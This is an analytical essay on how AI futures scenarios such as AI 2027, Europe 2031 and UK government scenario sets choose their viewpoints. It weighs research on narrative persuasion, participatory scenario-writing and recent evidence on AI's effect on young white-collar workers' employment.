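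Such overlaps are common. Juijn is one of the 79 named reviewers of *AI 2027*, and so is Korinek, who went on to work on the Anthropic Institute's economic scenarios. *Europe 2031* thanks Kokotajlo and Larsen and calls *AI 2027* a major inspiration. CFG generally used *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power as an upper limit for its own. None of this is improper, since few people can competently check a draft about AI research. But several scenarios feature a tight race between America and China, and the overlaps mean this can't be treated as agreement among independent forecasts.

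CFG also provides the most direct evidence that the people consulted can change a story. Its first draft assumed that a state-backed arms race over AI would lead to acute conflict. Experts described another possibility, a long standoff in which governments act more cautiously, and the scenario now has two endings. Care workers or claims clerks might also have changed the draft, though nobody knows how.

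### Discarding a quarter of the futures at once

CFG and GO-Science both used morphological analysis. In this method, scenario makers list the factors that matter most and are hardest to predict, give each a small number of possible outcomes, write out every combination, and discard those that don't make sense. GO-Science calls its factors critical uncertainties and treats each as an axis between two extreme but plausible outcomes. More than 70 experts contributed to its 2023 round, which had five axes and ended with the vote on the final five scenarios.

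CFG kept nine factors and treated each as something that either happens or doesn't, which gives $2^9 = 512$ combinations. Nobody can assess 512 stories one by one, so the team looked at outcomes in pairs and groups of three. If two outcomes can't occur together, every combination that contains both goes. The other seven factors are still free to vary, so one rejected pair removes $2^7 = 128$ combinations, a quarter of the total. (With five axes, it removes 8 of 32, which is also a quarter.)

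One pair that CFG rejected was an arms race between America and China without AI that automates AI research. The team thought governments wouldn't make AI a national security priority unless research was speeding up dramatically. This may be right, but the team dropped a quarter of the possible futures because of one judgement that a different group might not have made.

CFG and GO-Science also used criteria other than coherence. CFG left out futures in which anyone can download a powerful model and no large-scale misuse follows, because it thought futures with misuse were more relevant to policymakers. It didn't consider the omitted futures unlikely. The experts who voted on GO-Science's scenarios were choosing the most diverse and informative ones. What counts as informative depends on who needs the information, so the mayor of a town with one big call centre might have picked a different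 five.

The choice of factors probably matters even more than the choice of combinations. CFG started with 25 factors and removed "Job loss" and "Public backlash" from the core set. It defined job loss as AI raising American unemployment by at least five percentage points, and dropped it because it depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are, which another factor partly covers. It defined public backlash as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely, and dropped it because it matters mainly through its effects on other things, such as the chance of a treaty.

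A practical argument for being this strict is that each additional yes-or-no factor doubles the number of combinations, so putting these two back would have raised the total from 512 to 2,048. But without them, nothing that happens to ordinary families can distinguish one future from another. Families can only suffer the consequences or add to the pressure on a government. CFG says it deliberately omitted an extensive treatment of "day-to-day disruptions".

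### A separate score for lost jobs

GO-Science went the other way in June 2026. Its earlier set had treated labour displacement as part of adoption, meaning how widely people and businesses use AI. After feedback from peer reviewers, it made displacement a sixth uncertainty, so as not to confuse how much AI people use with what AI does to jobs. Its five scenarios score each uncertainty from 1 to 5:

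| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Labour displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Augmented Growth and Take-Off have the same adoption score. In Augmented Growth, most firms use AI to produce more, unemployment stays stable, and wages in exposed jobs generally rise. In Take-Off, unemployment rises above recession levels and only half the people AI replaces find new work. A single score combining adoption and displacement would have hidden this difference, which is the one a family would care about most.

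The table also gives a reason to doubt CFG's view that job loss largely follows from what AI can do. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI, but displacement scores 2 in one and 4 in the other. GO-Science attributes the low score partly to laws and social expectations that keep people involved in most tasks, and partly to a shortage of computing power. The scores are assumptions, so they can't prove that equally capable AI would have such different effects on jobs, but they do show that GO-Science, whose scenarios are similar to CFG's, found both outcomes coherent. An official who wants AI in hospitals without mass layoffs can look for what keeps the third column low while the second is high.

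Citizens and workers appear in all five narratives, but only as groups, and no narrative follows one person or family. In Slow Burn, hostile states use AI agents to talk persuasively with voters before elections, and displaced workers often take large pay cuts when they change careers. In Transformation Economy, opinion is split between people who gain from AI and people facing unemployment, there are large protests, and AI is the decisive political issue. In Take-Off, many young people prefer AI companions to human friends. A housing official would have to work out without help from the narratives what happens to mortgage payments when half of the replaced workers don't find another job.

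Public pressure also has little effect on policy in these futures. The British government takes no action in them, so ministers can't respond even to mass protests, and the narratives can't show whether people accept the decisions made on their behalf.

GO-Science acknowledges these gaps. It calls its framing deliberately "techno-political", suggests policymakers look further into issues such as job quality, loneliness and inequality, and encourages departments to write vignettes for their own areas. In its guide, it tells readers to discuss how people elsewhere, including citizens and service providers, would interpret the scenarios. Officials could have this discussion among themselves, but they would learn more by asking some citizens.

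### Stories by people outside the field

Participatory scenario-writing is a research method in which non-experts write or judge stories about a technology's future. It's fairly common in computing research. Of the 59 studies that Barnett and colleagues reviewed, non-experts wrote the scenarios alone in 20% and together with experts in 27%. In another 17%, experts wrote the scenarios and non-experts evaluated them.

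Taking part doesn't necessarily mean having much control. Barnett and colleagues sorted the studies by how much power participants had:

| Level | What participants do | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rank options or give feedback | 21 |
| Include | Alter scenarios that researchers began | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help create scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
| Own | Design everything and decide the outcome | 5 |

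The other three studies had no participants. In the five at the highest level, non-experts wrote everything. One of these involved indigenous communities in Namibia and Angola, and another involved working-class residents of Detroit. The review covers one digital library of computing research, so it describes what academics do, which may have little to do with the scenarios that reach ministers. Only 21 of its studies were mainly about AI.

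Kieslich and colleagues recruited 156 people in the European Union through an online panel in August and September 2023. They asked each person to write a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead, about how generative AI could harm the news. The writers were news consumers, technology developers, or content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and each story's main character had to belong to the writer's own group. The researchers removed stories that were off topic or looked AI-written, and found ten themes and fifty specific harms in the remaining 119.

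Worse journalism came up in nearly every story, and news consumers, content creators and developers all often wrote about lost jobs. News consumers wrote most about personal well-being, such as harassment and depression. Content creators gave the most detail on how the quality of the news would change, and developers raised most of the few security problems. Among content creators, 29% thought a proposed European rule requiring labels on AI-generated content wouldn't work at all, compared with 18% of developers and 15% of news consumers. These percentages represent only 11, 7 and 5 people, so they are weak evidence of a difference between the groups.

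This looks like good evidence that a writer's position shapes the story, but developers always wrote about developers and news consumers always wrote about news consumers, so we can't tell whether the writer's experience or the assigned character made the difference. Having some developers write about news consumers, and some news consumers write about developers, would separate the two. That might be difficult, because the researchers assigned familiar characters after people in an early trial had trouble imagining unfamiliar ones. This trouble is itself a reason to think that company leaders would struggle to write convincingly about households.

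Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, gave writers more freedom. They recruited 135 Americans and kept 106 stories about personal chatbots. The stories could be hopeful or gloomy, and each writer explained why the effects in their story mattered to them.

| | Effects on individuals | Effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 47 stories | 5 stories |
| Undesirable | 40 stories | 26 stories |

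A story could count in more than one category. The writers were fairly evenly divided about how chatbots would affect individuals, imagining confidence, companionship and faster work as well as dependence and lost skills. When they wrote about society, bad effects outnumbered good ones by five to one. The same person may gladly use a chatbot every day and still think that its spread will do harm, a combination that is hard to see from a boardroom or in a table of totals.

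### What each side left out

Experts had already listed job losses from automation among the harms of language models. The news stories added what the economic pressure feels like to someone who still has work. In one, a man named Alejandro has to decide whether to write an article with a tool he suspects is unreliable or take longer and do the research himself. In another, Marcos tries to carry on as usual, "but nobody called him anymore". Nobody dismisses Marcos in that passage, so a count of layoffs might well not include him. Kieslich and colleagues think earlier expert assessments had largely overlooked these economic pressures and moral trade-offs. The people who raised them were not complete outsiders, since a copywriter who is a layperson about AI is still an expert on copywriting.

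The chatbot stories departed further from the usual lists of concerns. Writers worried that people would stop thinking for themselves, or that human skill would lose its meaning. One expected people to abandon religion, and another expected fewer births because chatbot users would become isolated. Kieslich and colleagues report that most writers were concerned about what reliance on chatbots would do to people, even if the chatbots worked perfectly. Most were not concerned about unsafe or faulty chatbots, although the European Union's AI law mainly addresses safety.

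Many of the lay writers' news stories also include a protest or social movement, and in some of them governments respond with new rules. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the protest in Washington achieves nothing. People who write themselves into the future tend to give themselves an active role in it. That doesn't necessarily make their stories more accurate, since a 300-word story needs an ending and a victory for citizens is a satisfying one.

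Experts had noticed problems that the lay writers missed. None of the 119 news stories mentioned the environmental harms of AI, which several expert assessments include. Only a few stories, all by developers, mentioned loss of control over AI, the central danger in *AI 2027*.

### Paid writers, set questions and secrets

The instructions explain some of these gaps. Kieslich and colleagues asked about harm to the news, so it isn't surprising that nobody mentioned power stations, and the gloomy stories don't show whether the writers themselves were gloomy. The chatbot study allowed good effects, and its participants described plenty. Both studies also offered a £2 bonus for the best tenth of the stories, judged partly on creativity, which may have encouraged drama. A plausible but undramatic scenario, such as a clerk's job becoming slightly duller each year, probably wouldn't have won.

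The writers weren't a cross-section of the public either. In the news study, 71% had at least a bachelor's degree and 89% were white. Both studies used an online panel whose members do paid tasks on a computer, so they missed people who rarely go online. The panel members may also be unusually exposed to AI, since it can do many of the same tasks. The researchers discarded 17 news stories, partly because they suspected AI had written them.

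Differences within such small samples are easy to overread. In the chatbot study, 59% of white participants described undesirable effects, compared with 44% of other participants. This was the only statistically significant result in 18 tests, which compared nine characteristics against two outcomes. At the usual 5% threshold, about one test in 18 would come out significant by chance alone ($18 \times 0.05 = 0.9$). Kieslich and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

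Lay writers also know little about developments that companies and governments keep secret. Researchers asked them to write about news and chatbots, but a freer question wouldn't have told them about a model that a company was using only in-house. *Europe 2031* makes a related argument for listening to Silicon Valley. It concedes that some chief executives there profit from the boom and have made false claims, but argues that people close to the technology have predicted its progress far better than European sceptics have. This is a good reason to trust insiders about what AI will be able to do, but a much weaker reason to trust them about what a household will do when one income stops, because they have no special knowledge of that.

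Citizen panels could narrow the gap in knowledge. Members usually meet several times, hear from specialists and question them before reaching a view, whereas the chatbot writers spent an average of 45 minutes on the survey. Barnett and colleagues cite a citizen council that used scenarios to discuss how media companies personalise what people see. A panel on the AI transition could combine what the clerk knows about claims with what an engineer knows about agents. The panel would still depend on what specialists were free to share, and in February neither Larkfield nor the security official would have told members about the agent.

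## What the choice of viewpoint does to readers

Most people will never sit on a citizen panel, but many will read a story about AI told from a viewpoint its writer chose. The clearest way to find out how that choice affects readers is to write about the same events from opposite sides and give each version to different people.

### The same events from two sides

De Graaf and colleagues (2012), in *Identification as a mechanism of narrative persuasion*, ran two experiments of this kind. In the first, 120 people read a story about two characters with opposing goals, and each reader got only one character's perspective. According to the review *Stories in Action*, the story was about a job interview for a web designer, and one group followed the applicant. The perspective affected how strongly readers identified with the characters, meaning how far they took on a character's goals and outlook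 while reading. Their attitudes also moved towards those of the character they had followed. In the second experiment, 200 people read a different story about two characters with opposing opinions, and viewpoint again seemed to affect attitudes through identification.

De Graaf and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the viewpoint itself probably changed readers' attitudes. Their explanation, that readers identified with a character, is less certain because they couldn't assign identification at random. Readers who already agreed with a character may have found that character easier to identify with.

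The experiments were also small. If the first one split its readers evenly, 60 people read each version. With groups of that size, researchers have at least a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least $\sqrt{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 / 60} \approx 0.51$ standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers). Small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it, so the true effect of viewpoint could well be smaller than reported.

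Readers' own positions also affect which character they identify with. Hoeken, Kolthoff and Sanders (2016), in *Story Perspective and Character Similarity as Drivers of Identification of Narrative Persuasion*, gave 120 people, 60 of them law students, a story about a lawyer in conflict with another character. They then repeated the experiment with a story about a family doctor, this time including 60 medical students. Both the story's viewpoint and the reader's course of study affected identification. So an insurance executive reading about Larkfield might side with the board member more readily than a clerk would, but twenty pages from the Larkfield clerk's viewpoint could still affect whom the executive sides with.

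Putting a worker in the story isn't enough to produce this effect. *Evoking and Measuring Identification with Narrative Characters* emphasises privileged access to what a character perceives, wants and thinks of events. Readers get that access to Jacob in *Manna*, but not to Citrini's product manager or the three people in *The Big Drift*. A reader's indifference to those four characters would therefore be poor evidence about stories set in households.

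Stories built from experience may also change how readers regard people they disagree with. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which readers of stories made mostly of experiences reported more respect for and trust in people with other perspectives than readers of stories made mostly of opinions. A reader could respect the clerk more after reading her story and still oppose the policies she wants.

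### One person or a large number

A related claim is that one identified person moves people more than a statistic about thousands. In field experiments on charitable giving, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, taught or prompted people to recognise that they were giving inconsistently to identifiable and statistical victims. People then gave less to the identifiable victim but no more to the statistical ones. By analogy, a writer who keeps reminding readers that the clerk is one of 240,000 might make them care less about her without making them care more about the others.

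But the basic effect may not exist. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of repeated experiments, lists one replication, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and records it as failed. They estimated that the effect explained 0.0% of the variation in the outcome (95% confidence interval 0.0% to 0.3%). For two groups of equal size, even 0.3% would be a difference of only about $2\sqrt{0.003/0.997} \approx 0.11$ standard deviations.

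This weakens the common advice to illustrate unemployment figures with one person's story. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of viewpoint, because a donor who reads a description of a victim still sees that person from outside, whereas de Graaf's readers followed events from a character's perspective. The outcomes also differ, since people can change their minds about a policy without giving money.

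### Experiments with messages about AI

Researchers have recently tested many ways of talking about AI, but mostly with statements and headlines. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented politician's statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about automation and AI, and a control group read none. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

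Wanting a policy didn't lead people to act on it. The optimistic and balanced statements made people about three percentage points less willing to sign a petition. Across the whole survey, almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% signed on the website. An experiment that only asks people what they would do could badly overstate a story's political effect.

Telling people that powerful AI is close doesn't seem to have much effect either. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when it would arrive. According to ScienceBlog, the survey took place in March 2024 and the forecast years were 2026, 2030 and 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but hardly changed their support for retraining or a basic income. Respondents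 may have been harder to convince in early 2024 than they would be now.

Some critics worry that stories about extinction crowd out concern for people like the clerk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, who saw headlines about catastrophe, present-day harms or benefits. Respondents were much more concerned about immediate risks than catastrophic ones, and reading about catastrophe didn't reduce that concern. The result may not hold for *AI 2027*, which keeps a reader's attention on the boardroom for far longer than the few seconds it takes to read a headline.

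Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, four at a time, and asked which was most and which was least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers want to mobilise the public, and they measured which messages people preferred, not what people later did. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected a threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A reader gripped by a clerk's story could therefore respond by retraining rather than by pushing for new laws.

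### A story about the reader's own life

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made the reader the main character, though the stories were not about AI. Participants told a program about their circumstances, then worked with it to write a story about their own life in a possible future. In the first experiment, 1,007 people wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the second, 894 people wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily life.

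Other participants read an expert-written story on the same broad topic, or used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The results below are in standard deviations. Closeness is how relevant the risk felt to the participant's own life.

| Comparison | Science funding: closeness | Science funding: policy support | Satellites: closeness | Satellites: policy support |
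|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own story minus expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Own story minus unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Expert's story minus unrelated writing | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

The last row is approximate because it is the second row minus the first. It suggests that an ordinary story makes a risk feel about half a standard deviation closer but barely changes what people want done about it. If stories about AI work the same way, people who read about Lara's lay-off may start to feel that they could be laid off too, without changing their views on unemployment insurance.

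Prior knowledge also mattered. Among people unfamiliar with science funding, writing their own story raised policy support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's story, while among the rest the difference was close to zero. Many people have already heard a lot about AI and jobs, so the difference might also be small for a story about a laid-off clerk.

This still doesn't test viewpoint. In the first experiment, the expert's story was about a girl whose cancer was cured, so the events differed too, and one group wrote while the other read.

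### The missing experiment

None of these experiments with AI messages describes the same AI events to people from different viewpoints. Two other experiments come close. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) varied whether briefing packets described AI systems in human terms, and gave another group articles about large-scale dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gave each of 111 AI experts one of four texts, including a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The four texts had different authors, subjects and arguments, and each went to only about 28 people, so a difference between the groups would be weak evidence about the effect of viewpoint.

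Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose simulating future technologies and measuring how people react to controlled variations of the future. The Larkfield case would suit this method. One group of readers would follow the board member, and three other groups would follow the security official, the investor or the clerk's family. A fifth group would read an account that reports the events as totals. Every version would cover January to October and include the same release, price and layoffs.

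The board member learns about the agent nine months before the family does, so her story would naturally contain more information. To separate the effect of that information from the effect of viewpoint, the experimenters would need two sets of stories. In the first, readers would know only what their character could know. In the second, all readers would also get the same page of facts. If the differences between groups disappeared in the second set, they would have come from the information rather than the viewpoint.

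Each position would also need several characters, including a clerk who finds a better job, because the result might otherwise depend on one character's likeability. After reading, participants would estimate future unemployment and the chance of losing control of AI, say who should decide whether to release such an agent, and choose between policies. They could then sign a real petition, as in Battiston's survey, and would answer the same questions again a month later.

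To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, the experimenters would need $2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 / 0.16^2 \approx 613$ readers per version, or about 3,100 for all five. Two sets of stories would double that. This is affordable, given that Battiston and colleagues surveyed more than three times as many people as one set requires. Governments could also run such an experiment. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which covers its earlier set of scenarios, includes a study of how the public perceived them, and a future study could also vary whom the narratives follow.

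### Readers with power

Outside experiments, the AI scenarios with the best-documented influence come from insiders, investors and policy people. *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* (Pearl, 2026) notes that US Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. But showing that the scenario affected policy would require finding a decision that Vance would have made differently without it.

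Pearl also says that the Citrini memo caused stocks to dip. This is the easiest of the three cases to check because share prices are timestamped. A researcher could track share prices in the hours after the memo spread, comparing companies it criticised with similar ones it didn't mention. Even a clear gap wouldn't show that investors believed the memo's 10.2% unemployment figure, since some may have sold only because they expected other readers to sell.

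*Europe 2031* seems to have been most widely read among legislators. According to Pearl's summary, *The Guardian* reported that members of the European Parliament had read it, that it had informed unofficial talks between British and German diplomats, and that it had contributed to a "feverish discussion" of technological independence. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, found that it was widely discussed in Brussels tech circles.

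Two days after the scenario's release, the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its latest Fable model. The scenario had predicted that Europe would lose access to frontier models in 2029. European politicians would surely have discussed their dependence on American AI that month even without the scenario, so its influence is very hard to separate from that of the news. Juijn, one of the writers, told Schaefer that the scenario "plays into an existing sentiment" about Brussels, which suggests it gave some readers words for a frustration they already had.

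The viewpoint may have helped too. *Europe 2031* opens with its policy worker, Caroline, gripping a sink with shaking hands, and many of the people discussing it in Brussels have jobs like hers. The experiments with law and medical students suggest such readers would identify with her especially easily. But some rejected the portrayal. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute told Schaefer it was unfair to characterise EU policymakers as out of touch with AI.

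No worker-centred story about AI seems to have had a comparable, documented effect on policy. *Manna* has been available since 2003, but it has no known counterpart to Vance's remark or the market's reaction. The closest case involves a real household. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of expert warnings, then rose in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots, including that of Adam Raine. A rise in searches is not a change in policy, and a real death affects people in a way that no scenario does. Still, a family's loss seems to have led people to look up regulation when warnings from famous scientists had not.

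Fiction about ordinary families has also influenced debate about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that follows people in and around Kansas City, with affecting public opinion and policy. They think it worked partly because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. A film about AI and jobs would have some of the same advantage, because many people have been through a lay-off or watched a relative go through one.

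These cases can't show that stories set in boardrooms are more persuasive than stories set in kitchens. *AI 2027* and *Europe 2031* also had well-connected writers, and *Europe 2031* made explicit policy proposals. All three famous scenarios reached readers who could act on them. An investor can sell shares on the morning she reads a memo, and a member of parliament can raise a scenario in a committee, while someone who has just finished *Manna* has no obvious next step. Journalists are also more likely to notice one vice president reading a story than 100,000 shop workers reading it.

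### Written backwards, read as prediction

Pearl, who has written a book of hypothetical scenarios, thinks the influence of these documents is bad for the world. Pearl argues that a speculative writer starts from an apocalyptic ending and works backwards, including only the steps needed to get there. Readers then treat the result as a prediction, even if the writer tells them not to. Pearl warned readers of the book not to base decisions on it, but some asked for advice anyway.

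The first half of this argument doesn't fit every scenario. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, recommends writing forwards, by repeatedly asking what happens next and whether each government or company would really act that way. Working backwards isn't always a fault either. *AI 2040* deliberately aims at a chosen outcome, and readers can check each step whatever order the steps were written in. But a writer who needs a particular ending may leave out the steps that lead elsewhere. The death of Caroline's mother in *Europe 2031* may well move readers, but it has no bearing on whether Europe will run short of computing power.

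Pearl's point about how people read is better supported. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project blog, one commenter accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone there was "a year left", or maybe two. Kokotajlo replied that the team had always given a range of dates, with a median of 2028 for Kokotajlo and, from memory, 2030 or 2032 for Lifland. The commenter answered that 2027 had become the team's claim to fame, for better or worse. This is only one exchange, but it shows how easily readers can remember the date in a title and overlook the range of forecasts behind it.

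Labels may not help much, since *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact* found that readers were just as likely to take a character's perspective whether researchers presented a story as true or invented. The study supports Pearl only indirectly, because it measured how people engaged with the story, not whether they expected its events to happen. Menon and Zhang's results are also evidence against the idea that the public is easily frightened into supporting new policies. The risk Pearl describes may be greater among a few officials and investors, who read closely and can act at once.

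The AI Futures Project argues that scenarios are useful because vague proposals often prove unworkable when someone tries to write down the details. For example, a writer whose scenario has workers retrain after AI automates all office work must say which jobs they retrain for, whether there are enough of them, and how long it will be before robots can do those jobs too. Without these details, retraining sounds sensible because displaced workers found new jobs after earlier waves of automation.

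The team found a fault in its own plan this way. It wanted America and China to agree to a pause, but realised that neither could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. The team added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and this changed the policies it now recommends.

They also admit that a scenario can make guesses look like facts, and can make an event seem more likely simply because people can now picture it. Planners who use only one scenario are also more prone to anchoring, as Brookings (2020) warns, meaning they fix on a first estimate and never properly revise it. The team's remedy is to write many scenarios and favour policies that would work in most of them.

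Pearl and the AI Futures Project are partly talking about different people. Whoever writes a scenario gets most of the benefit, because they have to find and fix its contradictions. A minister who reads the finished text sees a smooth story but not the problems that were fixed in the drafts. Officials would therefore probably learn more by writing a rough page themselves than by reading someone else's polished 20,000 words.

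Readers would learn different things depending on whom they followed. Another commenter on the blog pointed out that anyone who writes a concrete scenario makes unstated assumptions about who is allowed to decide, who can overrule them, and who will comply without being forced. A writer whose scenario never leaves the White House is unlikely to question those assumptions. For a ministry planning retraining, the main question is whether there will be enough new jobs in two years. The clerk and her husband would first have to pay the mortgage while she was on the course, and if they couldn't, the policy would fail them within months, however many jobs there were at the end.

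## Work and family life compared with the record

Economists have followed families like the clerk's for decades after earlier layoffs, and American payroll records now run to the middle of 2026. These studies and records are enough to check much of what happens to workers in the stories, but not the endings.

### 1.5 million jobs below the line

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. It extends the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in American white-collar employment to the present. The trend gives about 33.4 million jobs, but the actual figure is about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or 4.5% (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute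 the shortfall to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs.

The size of the gap depends on the trend line used to measure it. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 anyway, for example because of an ageing workforce, the estimate would fall by nearly half a million jobs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap. RAISE US also has backers with a stake in the result. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among RAISE US's main partners. It's hard to guess whether their interests would push the estimate up or down, since a company that sells AI may want to persuade customers that it can replace staff while reassuring voters that it won't.

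*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has better data on who is missing. ADP, a payroll company, gave the Stanford economists anonymous monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, ending in June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with, split them into five groups, and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

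Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

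Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the drop came from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more young people leaving. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. The researchers do, however, cite suggestive evidence of extra layoffs among AI-exposed graduates in California.

### How much of it is AI

The economists call their results descriptive, not causal, and they publish most of the evidence a sceptic would want. The estimated gap between the most and least exposed jobs stays at 18 percentage points after they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. It also remains when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations. But adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points.

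How to interpret the halving depends on why education matters. Language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so education could be part of how AI affects jobs. If so, removing its influence hides some of AI's effect. But something else may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller figure is more accurate.

The timing also makes it hard to explain the whole decline as an after-effect of 2021. During the pandemic, exposed jobs for young people rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and they have since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise. The other 17 came after the jobs had returned to their old position, in a decline that continued for more than three years.

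The most serious doubt is whether the sample resembles the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in ADP's records but 2 points in the Census Bureau's large annual survey, where the margin of error included zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial firms, which would include an insurer like the clerk's, but disagree on education, health and public administration. A 19% shortfall is therefore believable for offices, but it can't be assumed to hold for every young worker in America.

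Anthropic sorts requests to Claude by whether the user hands over the task or works on it with the model. The best evidence that AI is involved is that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but didn't fall in a similar way where they mostly collaborate. An explanation based on interest rates or remote work wouldn't predict that difference.

Still, forecasters have been wrong about highly exposed jobs before. The researchers Frey and Osborne once gave four categories of work, including payroll and tax preparation services, at least a 97% probability of computerisation. Employment in the group grew by 19% over the next seven years, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025).

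Other economists have looked for the damage and found it elsewhere or not at all. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to examine unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026. The rate hadn't jumped compared with earlier summers, nor had it risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader measure didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

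This contradicts the payroll study less than it seems to. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but serves coffee counts as employed, like the Citrini memo's Uber driver, and young people's employment did grow in less exposed occupations. But this makes it harder to believe that many young people have no work at all.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) report nearly the opposite of Stanford's results. Across 321 occupations, they detected no effect on employment but found a 6.7% fall in real wage growth where people use AI heavily, concentrated among the lowest paid. They put the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Stanford's economists saw little difference in base pay. The employment results can both be right, because 22-to-25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the payroll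 sample and their losses would barely change an occupation's total. The pay results are harder to reconcile, although ADP's base salaries exclude tips, overtime and bonuses.

Employers in some offices are hiring markedly fewer young people, and AI is probably one reason. It could account for most of the decline or a small part of it.

### 450 applications

The jobs passage in *AI 2027* matches the record fairly well. Written in early 2025, before the payroll study appeared, it describes junior software engineers struggling while experienced people who can manage AI do well. Most of the fiction depicts the wrong event. In *Manna* and *Lay-offs*, people lose jobs they already have to machines.

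Irene Chang, 21, who appears in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), finished an engineering degree at Georgia Tech in May. By August she had sent about 450 applications for entry-level analyst jobs and done about 19 interviews, but had received no offers. *The Big Drift* describes a graduate with much the same experience in 2027, only a year later.

Chang can describe what happened to her, but not the moment AI took her job, because there may not have been one. One company may have bought an agent instead of hiring an analyst, and another may have preferred a different candidate. The two rejection emails would look the same, so Chang, like Lara in *Lay-offs*, could only guess at the cause.

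A writer who set the story in the boardroom would have a different problem. The clerk's insurer didn't replace the colleague who retired. Perhaps a manager cut the position from next year's budget, or perhaps nobody did even that. A novelist could write the budget meeting, but the person who would have been hired wouldn't be there. Unlike Proteus and Hertz in *Player Piano*, she and the manager never meet.

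People like her can show up only in the aggregate account, as the gap between two lines. No one could look through a list of graduates and identify the 1.5 million who would have had those jobs.

A writer could avoid this problem by borrowing the economists' method and following two sisters with the same degree, one who graduated in 2019 and one in 2026. The reader could see the difference between them even if neither sister knew what caused it. Their parents might be the best viewpoint characters, because they watched the same plan work for one daughter and then fail for the other. They would also notice the cost of having another adult in the house.

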